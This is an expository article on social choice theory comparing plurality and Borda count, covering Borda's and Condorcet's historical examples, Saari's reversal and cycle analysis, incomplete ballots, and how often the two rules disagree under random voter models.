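# Plurality and Borda count compared when full rankings are missing

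## The two rules and what can be missing from the ballots

Plurality and the Borda count are two rules for choosing one winner from a set of candidates. Plurality elects the candidate with the most first places. The Borda count gives candidates points for their place on each ballot, with more points for higher places, and elects the candidate with the highest total. The two rules can elect different candidates from the same votes. Plurality needs only each voter's first choice, while the standard Borda count needs a complete ranking. Voters often give less than a complete ranking, and finding the Borda winner then requires working out how far the incomplete ballots narrow down the result.

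### How the two rules score a ballot

Here, a ballot is one voter's ranking of all the candidates from best to worst, without ties. A profile is the collection of all the voters' ballots. There are n voters and m candidates.

A scoring rule assigns a fixed number of points to each place on the ballot and elects the candidate with the highest total. Lower places never earn more than higher ones, and first place earns more than last. Plurality is the scoring rule that gives 1 point for first place and 0 for every other place, so a candidate's plurality score is the number of ballots that rank that candidate first. With m candidates, the Borda count gives m−1 points for first place, m−2 for second, and so on down to 0 for last. A candidate's Borda score is the sum of these points over all ballots.

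If a voter ranks A first, B second and C third, plurality gives A 1 point and the others nothing, while the Borda count gives A 2 points, B 1 and C 0. If the voter then swaps B and C, the plurality scores stay the same, but B loses a Borda point and C gains one.

The Borda count is named after the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. In his 1784 memoir *On elections by ballot*, Borda used 3, 2 and 1 points where modern authors use 2, 1 and 0. The difference does not affect the result, because an extra point for every place raises every candidate's total by n. The equal steps between places do matter. Borda defended them by arguing that when a voter ranks B between A and C, there is no reason to think that the voter considers B closer in merit to one than to the other.

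### Borda points are head-to-head votes

A candidate's Borda points on a ballot equal the number of rivals who stand below that candidate. First place has m−1 rivals below it, second place has m−2, and last place has none. Each rival below is one head-to-head preference, since this voter would pick the candidate over that rival in a two-way contest. Adding up the ballots therefore gives the number of head-to-head preferences the candidate receives, summed over all rivals. If N(x, y) is the number of voters who rank x above y, then

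Borda score of x = the sum of N(x, y) over all rivals y.

Each pair of candidates shares n votes, so the average Borda score is n(m−1)/2. A candidate x has a majority margin of N(x, y) − N(y, x) against each other candidate y. The sum of these margins is twice x's Borda score, minus n(m−1), so it is positive if x is above the average and negative if x is below it. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) defines the Borda rule with a centred score of this kind, which ranks the candidates in the same order as the usual points.

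Head-to-head votes also support a different idea of who should win. A Condorcet winner beats every other candidate in head-to-head majority votes, and a Condorcet loser loses to every other candidate. Both terms are named after the Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's contemporary. A profile may contain neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives the standard example of three voters with the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Here A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

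A Condorcet winner, if one exists, ranks above each of its m−1 rivals on more than n/2 ballots, so its Borda score is above the average. By the same reasoning, a Condorcet loser's score is always below the average, so the Borda count never elects one. The Borda count can still fail to elect a Condorcet winner, because a score above the average need not be the highest.

### Borda's objection to plurality, and Condorcet's reply

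Borda had put his case to the French Academy of Sciences as early as 1770. His example has 21 voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 7 | A | C | B |
| 7 | B | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | A |

Plurality elects A, with 8 first places against 7 for B and 6 for C. Yet 13 of the 21 voters prefer B to A, and 13 prefer C to A, so A is the Condorcet loser. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who exhaust each other and then lose to a weaker third. The Borda count gives A 8 + 8 = 16 points, B 13 + 8 = 21 and C 13 + 13 = 26, the reverse of the plurality order.

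Borda blamed the form of the ballot, because a voter who names only B leaves the order of A and C unknown, and that order can decide which of them has the better claim. He also worked out that with m candidates, the rest of the rankings are irrelevant if one candidate has more than (m−1)/m of the first places, which is over two thirds with three candidates and over three quarters with four.

How far Borda overclaimed is a matter of reading. Merlin, Tataru and Valognes (2000), in *On the likelihood of Condorcet's profiles*, attribute to him the assertion that his count always picks the Condorcet winner. The memoir is less explicit. As Barnett, in *The French Connection*, pointed out in 2020, Borda did not even remark that C beats both rivals in his example. He did treat the highest total as the wish of the electors, and he showed that separate two-way elections lead to the same totals as his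 points. That equivalence holds if one adds up the votes from the two-way elections. If one asks instead who wins each of them, the answer can be a different candidate, and Condorcet published a counterexample in 1785, with 81 voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | A | B | C |
| 1 | A | C | B |
| 29 | B | A | C |
| 10 | B | C | A |
| 10 | C | A | B |
| 1 | C | B | A |

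A beats B by 41 votes to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. The Borda scores are 41 + 60 = 101 for A, 40 + 69 = 109 for B and 21 + 12 = 33 for C. B has the highest score because it loses to A by only one vote and beats C by a wider margin than A does. B also wins under plurality, with 39 first places to A's 31. No scoring rule puts A ahead of B, because each is ranked in the top two on 70 ballots and B has more first places.

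People still dispute whether this counts against Borda. The mathematician Donald Saari, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, removes 30 of the ballots, ten each of A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. He regards these as cancelling out because each candidate appears equally often in each place. Three more ballots (A-C-B, C-B-A and B-A-C) cancel in the same way. Of the 48 that remain, 28 rank B first and A second, and 20 rank A first and B second. On this view, B is the better choice, and A's one-vote win over B comes entirely from ballots that ought to cancel. A defender of Condorcet will answer that 41 of the 81 voters still prefer A to B, however Saari groups their ballots. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proved that no rule can both ignore such cancelling groups and always elect the Condorcet winner when one exists, so no rule can satisfy both sides.

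### The forms that missing data take

Everything so far assumes complete rankings. According to *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026), real elections with ranked ballots contain many partial ballots, except for a handful of elections in the Australian state of Victoria. The usual approach is to assume that each voter has a full ranking, only part of which is recorded. A completion of a partial ballot is any full ranking consistent with it.

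Ballots that list only first choices give exact plurality scores, but with three or more candidates they generally don't determine the Borda scores. In Borda's example, A gets 16 points from 8 first places. The other 13 voters ranked A last, but from their first choices alone, any of them could have ranked A second, so A's total could be anywhere from 16 to 29.

A top-k ballot ranks only the voter's k best candidates. Plurality scores are again exact, and a candidate's Borda score is exact if every ballot lists that candidate. With five candidates and k = 2, the two listed candidates earn 4 and 3 points, and the other three get 2, 1 and 0 in an unknown order. If k is m−1, nothing is missing, since only one candidate is left for last place. For shorter lists, a Borda count needs a convention for scoring the unranked candidates, and the choice can affect who wins.

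Some ballots leave gaps in the middle or at the top. For example, a voter may place both A and B above C without choosing between A and B. Such a ballot is a partial order, which fixes some comparisons and leaves others open. C scores exactly 0 under both rules, but A and B each have either a first place and 2 Borda points or no first place and 1 point. In general, a candidate's plurality score is exact if every ballot shows whether the candidate comes first. The Borda score is exact if every ballot shows how many rivals are below the candidate, which is a stricter condition for a candidate whom nobody ranks first.

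Pairwise totals are enough to calculate exact Borda scores, but generally not plurality scores. Suppose a survey reports, for every pair of candidates, how many of the n voters prefer each one, but not which answers came from the same person. A candidate's Borda score is the sum of the votes they receive across all their pairs. Plurality scores also depend on how each voter's answers fit together. For example, two voters with the rankings A-B-C and C-B-A split every pair one vote to one, and so do two voters with B-A-C and C-A-B. Every Borda score is 2 in both cases, but B's plurality score is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. If the survey covers only some pairs, or asks only some voters about each pair, the Borda scores must also be estimated.

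Complete rankings from a sample of voters give exact plurality and Borda scores for that sample, but only estimates for the whole electorate. A larger random sample makes these estimates more accurate. Collecting more ballots that record only first choices does not provide any information about second choices.

### The preferred rule and the defensible winner

The rule one would want with full data is a separate question from the winner one can justify with the data at hand. Suppose a committee thinks the Borda count is fairer but has collected only first choices. It can name the plurality winner with certainty, but it would be mistaken to present that candidate as the Borda winner, because the Borda count may elect someone else. It can report which candidates are possible Borda winners, meaning that they win under some completion of the ballots, or whether one is a necessary winner, who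 wins under every completion. It can also estimate the missing rankings and say that it has done so.

Difficulty in finding the Borda winner is not evidence that plurality would be the better rule if the rankings were complete. The effort of ranking candidates is a legitimate reason to choose plurality before an election. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that ranking a long list can be very demanding and that simpler ballots make a rule easier to use. But that reason doesn't help someone who has already chosen Borda and now has incomplete ballots to count.

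### Two models of random votes

Researchers often generate artificial profiles to find out how often rules disagree, or how well partial ballots predict the result from full ones. In the impartial culture model, every voter draws a ranking at random, independently of the others, and all m! rankings of the m candidates are equally likely. With three candidates, each ranking has probability 1/6. No candidate has an advantage in expectation, so in a large electorate the candidates' shares of first places and of Borda points are nearly equal, and small random differences determine the winner.

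The Mallows model starts from a central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the further they are from it. The distance between two rankings is the smallest number of swaps of adjacent candidates that turns one into the other. A ranking at distance d from the central ranking has a probability proportional to φ^d, where the spread parameter φ runs from 0 (all ballots identical) to 1 (impartial culture, where every ranking is equally likely). For three candidates with the central ranking A-B-C and φ = 0.5, the weights are 1 for A-B-C, 0.5 for each of the two rankings at distance one, 0.25 for each of the two at distance two, and 0.125 for C-B-A. The weights sum to 2.625, so about 38% of voters are expected to hold the central ranking and about 5% its reverse.

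Neither model describes a real electorate. In *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice*, Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2024) call impartial culture "highly unrealistic", but they accept it as a common yardstick and found it in 54.6% of the papers they surveyed on ranked elections. Merlin and colleagues regard it as a rather extreme case. The Borda count fails to elect the Condorcet winner in almost 10% of three-candidate cases under impartial culture, and does better under models with more agreement among voters.

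The Mallows model is easier to justify. Statisticians have fitted it to ranking data, sometimes from actual elections, and *An autocomplete model for elections* (2026) lists the American Psychological Association's 1980 presidential election among the much-studied cases for such models. Boehmer and colleagues also cite work in which Mallows profiles cover the range of real elections well. A model with a single central ranking cannot represent two camps with opposite views, so some researchers mix several Mallows models. Extreme polarisation may matter less than it seems, though. In *Drawing a Map of Elections*, Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues (2025) compared real and artificial profiles by the share of voters who put each candidate in each place, and found that real ones rarely came close to an even split between opposite rankings. Those shares determine both the plurality and the Borda scores,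 so the measure suits the present comparison.

Boehmer and colleagues warn that the same φ in the Mallows model implies different levels of disagreement for different numbers of candidates. At φ = 0.5, a voter is expected to disagree with the central ranking on about 30% of candidate pairs when there are three candidates, but on only about 9% when there are twenty.

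## Scoring the same ballots by both rules, and why the winners differ

### A 62-voter example

Ayadi, Ben Amor and Lang (2020), in *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots*, use an election with 62 voters and four candidates to illustrate two rules based on head-to-head votes. The same ballots also separate plurality from the Borda count:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
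| 20 | A | D | C | B |
| 10 | B | C | D | A |
| 15 | C | D | B | A |
| 17 | D | C | A | B |

Counting how often each candidate holds each place leads to these scores:

| Candidate | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Plurality score | Borda score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 0 | 17 | 25 | 20 | 77 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 15 | 37 | 10 | 45 |
| C | 15 | 27 | 20 | 0 | 15 | 119 |
| D | 17 | 35 | 10 | 0 | 17 | 131 |

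D's Borda score, for example, is 17 × 3 + 35 × 2 + 10 × 1 = 131. The four totals add up to 372, which is 6 points for each of the 62 voters, so the average is 93. Plurality elects A, but the Borda count elects D and puts A third, well below the average.

A and D have similar numbers of first places but very different numbers of second places. A has three more first places than D, worth 9 Borda points, and seven more third places, worth 7. But D has 35 second places, worth 70 points, and A has none, so D beats A by 70 − 16 = 54 points. Plurality counts only first places, so under that rule A leads D by three. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) attributes plurality's trouble with three or more candidates to this neglect of lower places.

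D leads A under many scoring rules besides Borda. Suppose a first place earns 1 point, a second s, a third t and a last place 0, with t no larger than s. D then has 17 + 35s + 10t points and A has 20 + 17t, so D is ahead when 35s > 3 + 7t. Since t is at most s, D leads under any such rule that gives a second place more than 3/28, or about 11%, of the points for a first place.

D also wins every head-to-head vote, beating A by 42 votes to 20, C by 37 to 25 and B by 52 to 10, so D is the Condorcet winner. D does better than A against both other candidates. Against B, D gets 52 votes and A gets 37, and against C, D gets 37 and A gets 20. D therefore "ordinally dominates" A, in the terminology of *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice* (Nehring, 2018). A candidate's Borda score is the sum of its head-to-head votes, and every term in that sum is lower for a dominated candidate than for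 the candidate who dominates it. The Borda count therefore never elects a dominated candidate, and Nehring shows that no other scoring rule can guarantee this.

### When second places overturn a lead in first places

With three candidates, a single number s between 0 and 1 describes any scoring rule. In *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes*, Saari (1999) gives 1 point for a first place, s for a second and 0 for a third. Plurality has s = 0, and the Borda count has s = 1/2 because its usual scores of 2, 1 and 0 are divided by two.

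Let F(x) be the number of voters who rank x first, and S(x) the number who rank x second. The score of x is F(x) + s·S(x). If A has more first places than B, then B overtakes A when

s × [S(B) − S(A)] > F(A) − F(B).

Under the Borda count, s = 1/2, so B overtakes A when B's lead in second places is more than twice A's lead in first places. To win the election, B must also outscore C.

The same condition can be stated in terms of last places. Each candidate's first, second and last places add up to n, so B's surplus of second places equals A's lead in first places plus A's surplus of last places. B therefore overtakes A under Borda when A's surplus of last places is larger than A's lead in first places. If A leads by ten first places, for example, B overtakes it only if A has more than ten extra last places.

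In Borda's own example with 21 voters, A has 8 first places and no second places, B has 7 of each, and C has 6 first places and 14 second places. C has two fewer first places than A but 14 more second places, so they tie when s is 2/14, or 1/7. B ties with them at the same value, and all three have 8 points. The order is A, B, C for any lower s and C, B, A for any higher s.

Saari gives an example with 114 voters in which plurality, Borda and Condorcet each favour a different candidate:

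| Voters | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 33 | A | B | C |
| 25 | C | A | B |
| 17 | C | B | A |
| 14 | B | C | A |
| 25 | B | A | C |

C wins under plurality with 42 first places, against 39 for B and 33 for A. If a first place scores 1 point, a second place s points and a third place 0, B overtakes C once s is above 3/36, or 1/12, because B has 3 fewer first places than C but 36 more second places (50 against 14). Borda sets s at 1/2, so B wins. A beats each rival head-to-head by 58 votes to 56 but doesn't win for any value of s, because A has as many second places as B and fewer first places.

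If the plurality winner also has the fewest last places, that candidate is the Borda winner too. The candidate with the fewest last places wins at the other end of the scale, s = 1, under a rule called antiplurality. Each score changes along a straight line as s rises, so a candidate who leads at both ends leads everywhere in between, including at Borda's value of s. Merlin and colleagues use this fact to test whether all scoring rules elect the same candidate. They put agreement between plurality and Borda at about 76% under impartial culture.

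If different candidates win at s = 0 and s = 1, the Borda winner can be a third candidate. In another of Saari's examples, with 54 voters, A has 22 first places and 16 second places, B has 25 and 4, and C has 7 and 34. B wins when s is below 1/4, A wins between 1/4 and 5/6, which includes the Borda value of 1/2, and C wins above 5/6.

### Majority favourites and Condorcet losers

A candidate whom more than half the voters rank first always wins under plurality, but the Borda count can elect someone else. Suppose three voters have the ranking A-B-C and two have B-C-A. Plurality elects A by three first places to two. The Borda scores are 6 for A, 7 for B and 2 for C, so B wins. A's extra first place is worth two points, while B's three second places are worth three. With three candidates, a majority's first choice can lose under Borda only if there are at least five voters. Any majority among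 fewer voters is at least two thirds of them, and with exactly two thirds, B can at best tie.

Whether B is a bad choice depends on how one interprets the rankings. The philosopher Michael Dummett defended the Borda count as a rough measure of how strongly voters prefer one option to another, judged by how many other options they place in between (quoted in Risse 2005, *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*). In the five-voter election, the two B-C-A voters put C between B and A, while the other three put B directly below A. On Dummett's reading, the minority cares more about the choice between A and B than the majority does.

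That reading is hard to support from the ballots alone. The three A-B-C voters may think B is almost as good as A, or they may think B is terrible and C slightly worse. B's advantage also depends on C, whom every voter ranks below B. Without C on the ballot, A would beat B by three votes to two. Nehring regards this sensitivity to inferior candidates as a serious fault of the Borda count.

Plurality has the opposite weakness, since it can elect a Condorcet loser, as it did in Borda's example. Nine voters are enough:

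| Voters | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | B | A |

A wins under plurality with 4 first places, against 3 for B and 2 for C. But A loses head-to-head to both B and C by 5 votes to 4, so A is the Condorcet loser. The Borda count elects B with 12 points, ahead of A with 8 and C with 7.

More than five in nine voters can oppose a plurality winner. In *Which is better*, Saari (2006) gives a family of examples in which k voters rank the candidates A-B-C, k rank them B-A-C, and k+1 rank them C-A-B. C wins under plurality by one vote, although nearly two thirds of the voters rank C last when k is large. With k = 10, C has 11 first places and the others have 10 each, but 20 of the 31 voters rank C last. The Borda scores are 41 for A, 30 for B and 22 for C.

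The Borda count never elects a Condorcet loser. Such a candidate L has N(L, y) < n/2 against each of its m−1 rivals y, so its Borda score is below the average of n(m−1)/2, and some other candidate must score above that average.

The proof shows that L's Borda score is below average, but not necessarily last. In the nine-voter election, C beats A head-to-head, but A has one more Borda point because C loses to B by seven votes to two. A Condorcet winner does always rank above a Condorcet loser, since the winner's Borda score is above average and the loser's is below.

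Nehring extends the proof to weighted averages. Whatever weights one gives the rivals, the candidate with the highest average majority margin against them isn't a Condorcet loser. Among scoring rules, though, only Borda gives this protection, at least with three candidates. Saari shows that for every other value of s, any order of the candidates can occur together with any head-to-head results, so each of those rules elects a Condorcet loser in some elections.

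### Ballots that are exact opposites

Saari traces the difference between plurality and Borda to pairs of ballots that reverse each other. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates A-B-C and another ranks them C-B-A. If first, second and third place earn 1, s and 0 points, A and C each get 1 point from the pair and B gets 2s. Under Borda, s is 1/2, so all three candidates get 1 point and the pair doesn't affect the result. Under plurality, s is 0, so A and C each gain a point on B. Reverse pairs cancel under Borda for any number of candidates m. If a candidate earns one point for each rival ranked below it, a candidate with j rivals below it on one ballot has m−1−j below it on the other, so every candidate gets m−1 points from the pair.

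Borda's 21-voter example consists mostly of such pairs. Seven A-C-B ballots reverse seven B-C-A ballots, and the single A-B-C ballot reverses one of the six C-B-A ballots. Removing these eight pairs leaves five voters, all with the ranking C-B-A. The Borda scores for A, B and C fall from 16, 21 and 26 to 0, 5 and 10, so the gaps stay the same. All 8 of A's first-place votes were in the removed pairs, so its plurality win came entirely from ballots that cancel out under Borda.

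The 62-voter election contains ten reverse pairs, because B-C-D-A is the opposite of A-D-C-B. Removing them leaves ten voters with A-D-C-B, 15 with C-D-B-A and 17 with D-C-A-B. D now wins under plurality with 17 first places, followed by C with 15, A with 10 and B with none. Each Borda score falls by 30, to 101 for D, 89 for C, 47 for A and 15 for B. Both rules now give the order D, C, A, B.

Removing pairs isn't always enough. In the five-voter election with three A-B-C ballots and two B-C-A ballots, no ballot is the reverse of another, yet the rules disagree. To make them agree, one has to add pairs. With three candidates, a Borda score is twice the number of first places plus the number of second places, so

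plurality score = (Borda score − number of second places) / 2.

If all three candidates had the same number of second places, the two rules would rank them identically. Adding a reverse pair of ballots with A in the middle gives A two more second places and leaves the gaps between the Borda scores unchanged. One can therefore add such pairs until the second places are equal, first doubling the original profile if any two candidates' second-place counts differ by an odd number.

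Doubling the five-voter election gives six A-B-C ballots and four B-C-A ballots. A then has no second places, B has six and C has four. Adding three reverse pairs with A in the middle and one with C in the middle gives each candidate six second places. The plurality scores are then 7 for A, 8 for B and 3 for C, and the Borda scores are 20, 22 and 12, so B wins under both rules. The same method works for any three-candidate profile, and in this sense reverse pairs account for the whole difference between plurality and Borda.

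Saari's full analysis divides a three-candidate profile into four parts. One contains every ranking equally often and doesn't affect who wins. On the "Basic" part, all scoring rules and head-to-head votes give the same order. The "Condorcet" part comes from cycles such as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. It changes the head-to-head results but not the difference between any two candidates' scores, whatever the value of s. The "Reversal" part comes from opposite ballots. It changes the result of every scoring rule except Borda but doesn't affect the head-to-head margins. The Borda order therefore depends only on the Basic part, while the plurality order depends on the Basic and Reversal parts. Some of these parts can contain negative numbers of voters, so they are a method of calculation rather than actual groups of voters.

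With four or more candidates, scoring rules other than the Borda count also cancel opposite ballots. *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (2025) discusses the Positive/Negative rule, which gives a candidate 1 point for a first place and −1 for a last place. When two ballots rank the candidates in opposite orders, the first-place candidate on each is last on the other, so every candidate's total is 0. With three candidates, this rule is the Borda count with 1 subtracted from the score for each place, but with four it differs because second and third place both score 0.

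### Should opposite ballots cancel?

Saari's argument starts with two-candidate elections. If 20 voters prefer A to B and 18 prefer B to A, 18 votes from each side offset each other, and the remaining two decide the result. Two voters with opposite rankings of three candidates disagree about every pair, so Saari thinks their votes should also offset each other.

Saari also considers what should happen if every voter filled in the ballot upside down by mistake. One would expect the correct result to be the reverse of the announced one. Suppose five voters rank the candidates A-C-B, three A-B-C, five B-C-A and three C-B-A. A wins under plurality with 8 first places, ahead of B with 5 and C with 3. Reversing every ballot produces the same 16 ballots, so A wins again by the same score. If reversed ballots must reverse the result, the only acceptable result here is a complete tie, which the Borda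 count gives, with 16 points for each candidate. Saari concludes that anyone who prefers plurality has to explain why A-B-C and C-B-A together should put A and C ahead of B, and by how much.

Risse rejects Saari's wider case for Borda but agrees that cancelling opposite ballots captures an important aspect of neutrality. He mentions only one possible doubt, which is that one voter in the pair finds C bad and the other finds A bad, and this might count in favour of B. That would justify giving the middle candidate more than Borda does, with s above 1/2, so it doesn't support plurality, which gives the middle candidate nothing.

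Risse's main objection is to cancelling cycles, which Saari's case for Borda over Condorcet depends on. Risse argues that removing the cycle A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B takes two votes from "A over B" but only one from "B over A", with the same imbalance in the other two pairs. Someone who thinks head-to-head votes should decide an election has no reason to consider the removal neutral.

Saari also argues against relying on head-to-head votes because the totals from such a cycle could equally have come from voters with circular preferences, who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Majority voting gives the same result in both cases, so in Saari's view it discards the information that the voters are rational. Risse answers that both sides of the debate assume voters with proper rankings, and that the Borda count isn't defined for anyone else. Saari disputes the last point in his 2006 reply, *Which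 is better*. He argues that because the paper derives Borda scores from head-to-head totals, the count can also handle circular preferences, which it treats as a tie.

None of this distinguishes plurality from Borda, because a cycle gives each candidate one first place and so also cancels under plurality. Risse's more general argument does apply to plurality. He had already defended the view that several voting rules can be reasonable for the same ballots, and he maintained it against Saari's criticism in *Democracy and Social Choice* (Risse 2003). In the 2005 article he argues that no one can say which ballots cancel without first taking a position on what the vote is for. Saari complained of a "lack of substance" in Risse's use of the word "reasonable".

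Risse doesn't use his argument to defend plurality, but a supporter of plurality could. If the purpose of an election is to find the candidate with the largest group of first-choice supporters, then the ballots A-B-C and C-B-A count as one vote for A, one for C and none for B, and there is no reason to treat them as a three-way tie. This position is consistent, but it limits what one can claim for the winner. In the 62-voter election, A has the largest group of first-choice supporters, but 42 voters prefer D to A.

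## How often the two rules pick different winners

Under impartial culture, plurality and the Borda count elect different candidates in about 24% of three-candidate elections with many voters. The rate is higher with more candidates, and usually lower when voters' opinions are more alike. For impartial culture, one can calculate this rate from the correlation between a candidate's plurality and Borda scores alone.

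### The correlation between the two scores

Take one voter with a random ranking, and one candidate x. Let X be 1 if the voter ranks x first and 0 otherwise, and let Y be x's Borda points on that ballot. X equals 1 with probability 1/m, and Y is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m−1. Therefore

variance of X = (m−1)/m²

variance of Y = (m²−1)/12.

Whenever X is 1, Y is m−1, so the average of X × Y is (m−1)/m. Subtracting the product of the separate averages, 1/m and (m−1)/2, leaves

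covariance of X and Y = (m−1)/(2m).

The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, which simplifies to

ρ = √(3/(m+1)).

Because voters draw their rankings independently, the variances and the covariance all grow in proportion to n, so a candidate's plurality and Borda totals have the same correlation as the candidate's points on one ballot. The correlation is 1 with two candidates, where the rules are identical, 0.87 with three, 0.77 with four, 0.61 with seven and 0.38 with twenty. It falls because, with more candidates, more of the variation in Borda scores comes from places below first, which plurality does not count.

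### From correlation to agreement

In a large electorate, the scores closely follow a normal distribution around their averages. Suppose each candidate gets two normally distributed numbers with correlation ρ, one for plurality and one for Borda, independently of the other candidates. The rules agree if the same candidate has the highest number under both. Real scores add up to a fixed total, so they aren't independent between candidates. Subtracting each rule's average from its numbers reproduces that dependence without changing who wins, so the probability of agreement is the same.

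With three candidates, that probability has a closed formula:

agreement = 1/3 + (3/(4π²)) × [arccos(−ρ)² − arccos(ρ/2)²],

with the angles in radians. The terms ρ and ρ/2 come from the candidates' leads over each other. A's plurality lead over B has correlation ρ with A's Borda lead over B, and ρ/2 with A's Borda lead over C. If ρ is 0, the formula gives 1/3, the chance that two unrelated draws pick the same candidate. If ρ is 1, it gives 1.

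The same formula appears in computer science, in the performance guarantee of the best known fast algorithm for dividing the points of a network into three groups so that as many links as possible run between groups. The three candidates' scores, measured from their average, can be plotted as a point in a plane, where each candidate wins in one 120-degree sector. The formula gives the chance that two correlated random points land in the same sector. Heilman (2026) studied the network problem in *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT* and proved that, for correlations from −1/2 to 2/5, these sectors are the best possible division by a measure called noise stability. The correlation needed here, 0.87, is outside that range, but the formula for the sectors holds at any correlation.

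For plurality and Borda with three candidates, ρ = √3/2, so arccos(−ρ) is 2.618 and arccos(ρ/2) is 1.123. The formula gives

1/3 + (3/39.478) × (6.854 − 1.261) = 0.758.

Merlin and colleagues list 0.75834, calculated from an older formula by William Gehrlein and Peter Fishburn.

The formula also helps to settle a dispute about how often scoring rules disagree. All scoring rules elect the same candidate exactly when plurality and antiplurality agree, and these two have a correlation of 1/2. For that correlation, the formula gives 53.5% agreement, so at least two scoring rules disagree in 46.5% of elections. In 1999, Saari and Maria Tataru put this figure at about 69%. *Puzzle 46*, a page on rangevoting.org, reports that one simulation found 47% and that another, by Gehrlein and Dominique Lepelley, gave the same answer.

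Agreement falls with more candidates because the correlation is lower and there are more possible winners. For seven candidates, the expansion of the agreement probability in powers of ρ has a constant term of 1/7. The mean and variance of the largest of seven normal draws determine the next two terms, which bring the total to 0.39. The remaining terms can add at most another 0.09. The rules therefore agree in between 39% and 49% of large seven-candidate elections under impartial culture.

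### Which rule elects the Condorcet winner when they disagree

Merlin and colleagues also calculated that, with three candidates under impartial culture, both rules elect the Condorcet winner in 65.7% of large elections. Plurality elects the Condorcet winner in 69.1%, so it is the only one of the two to do so in 3.4%. Figures in *On the Likelihood of the Borda Effect* (Kamwa, 2019) imply that Borda elects the Condorcet winner in 82.2%, so Borda alone does so in 16.5%.

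The rules disagree in 24.2% of elections. When they do, Borda elects the Condorcet winner about 68% of the time and plurality about 14%. In the remaining cases, either there is no Condorcet winner or neither rule elects that candidate. Someone who accepts Condorcet's standard should usually prefer the Borda winner when the two rules disagree, at least under this model.

### When every vote count is equally likely

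Another common model is the impartial anonymous culture. With three candidates, there are six possible rankings, and a vote count specifies how many voters hold each one. The model makes every possible vote count equally likely, so lopsided electorates are much more common than under impartial culture.

Gehrlein and Lepelley (2010), in *The Value of Research Based on Simple Assumptions about Voters' Preferences*, describe an urn that can produce both models. It starts with six balls, one for each ranking. Each voter draws a ball, adopts its ranking and puts it back. This produces impartial culture. If each voter also adds another ball with the same ranking, later voters become more likely to have the same rankings as earlier ones, and the result is the impartial anonymous culture.

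In a large electorate, one can find the agreement probability by measuring volumes in the space of possible vote counts. Suppose A wins under plurality. B then has a higher Borda score than A with probability 1/10, and so does C. Both do with probability 13/540. The probability that the rules disagree is therefore

1/10 + 1/10 − 13/540 = 19/108,

or 17.6%, and they agree with probability 89/108, or 82.4%. Some similarity between voters thus removes about a quarter of the disagreements found under impartial culture.

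McIntee (2015), in *Geometric Ways of Understanding Voting Problems*, obtained a disagreement rate of about 16.5% under this model for elections that have a Condorcet winner. That is consistent with a slightly higher rate across all elections. The exact figure is doubtful because McIntee assumed that Borda fails to elect an existing Condorcet winner in 13 of 135 cases, whereas Kamwa's results imply 12 of 135.

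The two rules also differ when there are several seats to fill. *On some k-scoring rules for committee elections* (Diss, Kamwa and Tlidi, 2020) compared five ways of electing a committee of k members under the impartial anonymous culture. Electing the k candidates with the highest Borda scores agreed most often with a rule in which each voter votes for k candidates. Electing the k with the highest plurality scores agreed most often with the Chamberlin–Courant rule, which scores a committee by the Borda points each voter gives their favourite member.

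### Why a larger electorate does not remove the disagreement

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Likely Are Two Voting Rules Different?* that the probability of two scoring rules electing different winners does not shrink to zero as the electorate grows if their point vectors are linearly independent, meaning that neither is a multiple of the other. Checking this condition requires first subtracting the last-place points from every entry in each vector, because 3, 2, 1 and 2, 1, 0 are different vectors for the same rule. Plurality and Borda meet the condition whenever there are at least three candidates.

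The theorem covers even very similar rules. Suppose a second place is worth a tenth of a first place instead of nothing. This rule still picks a different winner from plurality in 4.3% of large three-candidate elections under impartial culture, according to values published by Merlin and colleagues.

In *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, Yu and colleagues use the smoothed model of Xia (2020), which is more general than impartial culture. The model borrows from a method for analysing algorithms in which an adversary chooses a difficult input and random noise then changes it slightly. In the voting version, the adversary assigns each voter a probability distribution over rankings from a permitted set, and each voter draws a ranking from their own distribution. As *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (2020) explains, the voters' underlying preferences may depend on each other in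 any way, and only the noise has to be independent.

"Maximum likelihood" here means the highest probability of disagreement that the adversary can bring about, not the statistical method of the same name. If the permitted set contains only the uniform distribution, the adversary has no choice, so the maximum is the probability of disagreement under impartial culture.

If the adversary can use Mallows models with any central ranking and a small amount of noise, the maximum probability of disagreement approaches 1 in a large electorate. The adversary can assign central rankings in the same proportions as the ballots in the 62-voter election, so that A almost certainly wins under plurality and D under Borda. If the adversary instead gives every voter the central ranking A-D-C-B, A almost certainly wins under both rules, and the probability of disagreement approaches 0.

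The theorem therefore shows that the choice of rule can matter even in a large electorate. It gives only the maximum rate of disagreement that the model allows, not a typical rate.

### How often plurality elects a Condorcet loser

Researchers call the election of a Condorcet loser the strong Borda paradox. Whenever plurality elects a Condorcet loser, the two rules disagree, because the Borda count never elects one.

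With three candidates and a large electorate, Kamwa puts the probability that plurality elects the candidate who loses every head-to-head contest at 3.4% under impartial culture and 2.8% under the impartial anonymous culture. Gehrlein and Lepelley report 3.7% and 3.0% because they count only elections with a Condorcet winner. Multiplying their figures by the probability that one exists, about 91% and 94%, gives Kamwa's. The plurality order is the exact opposite of the head-to-head order, as in Borda's 21-voter example, in 1.3% and 1.1% of elections with a Condorcet winner.

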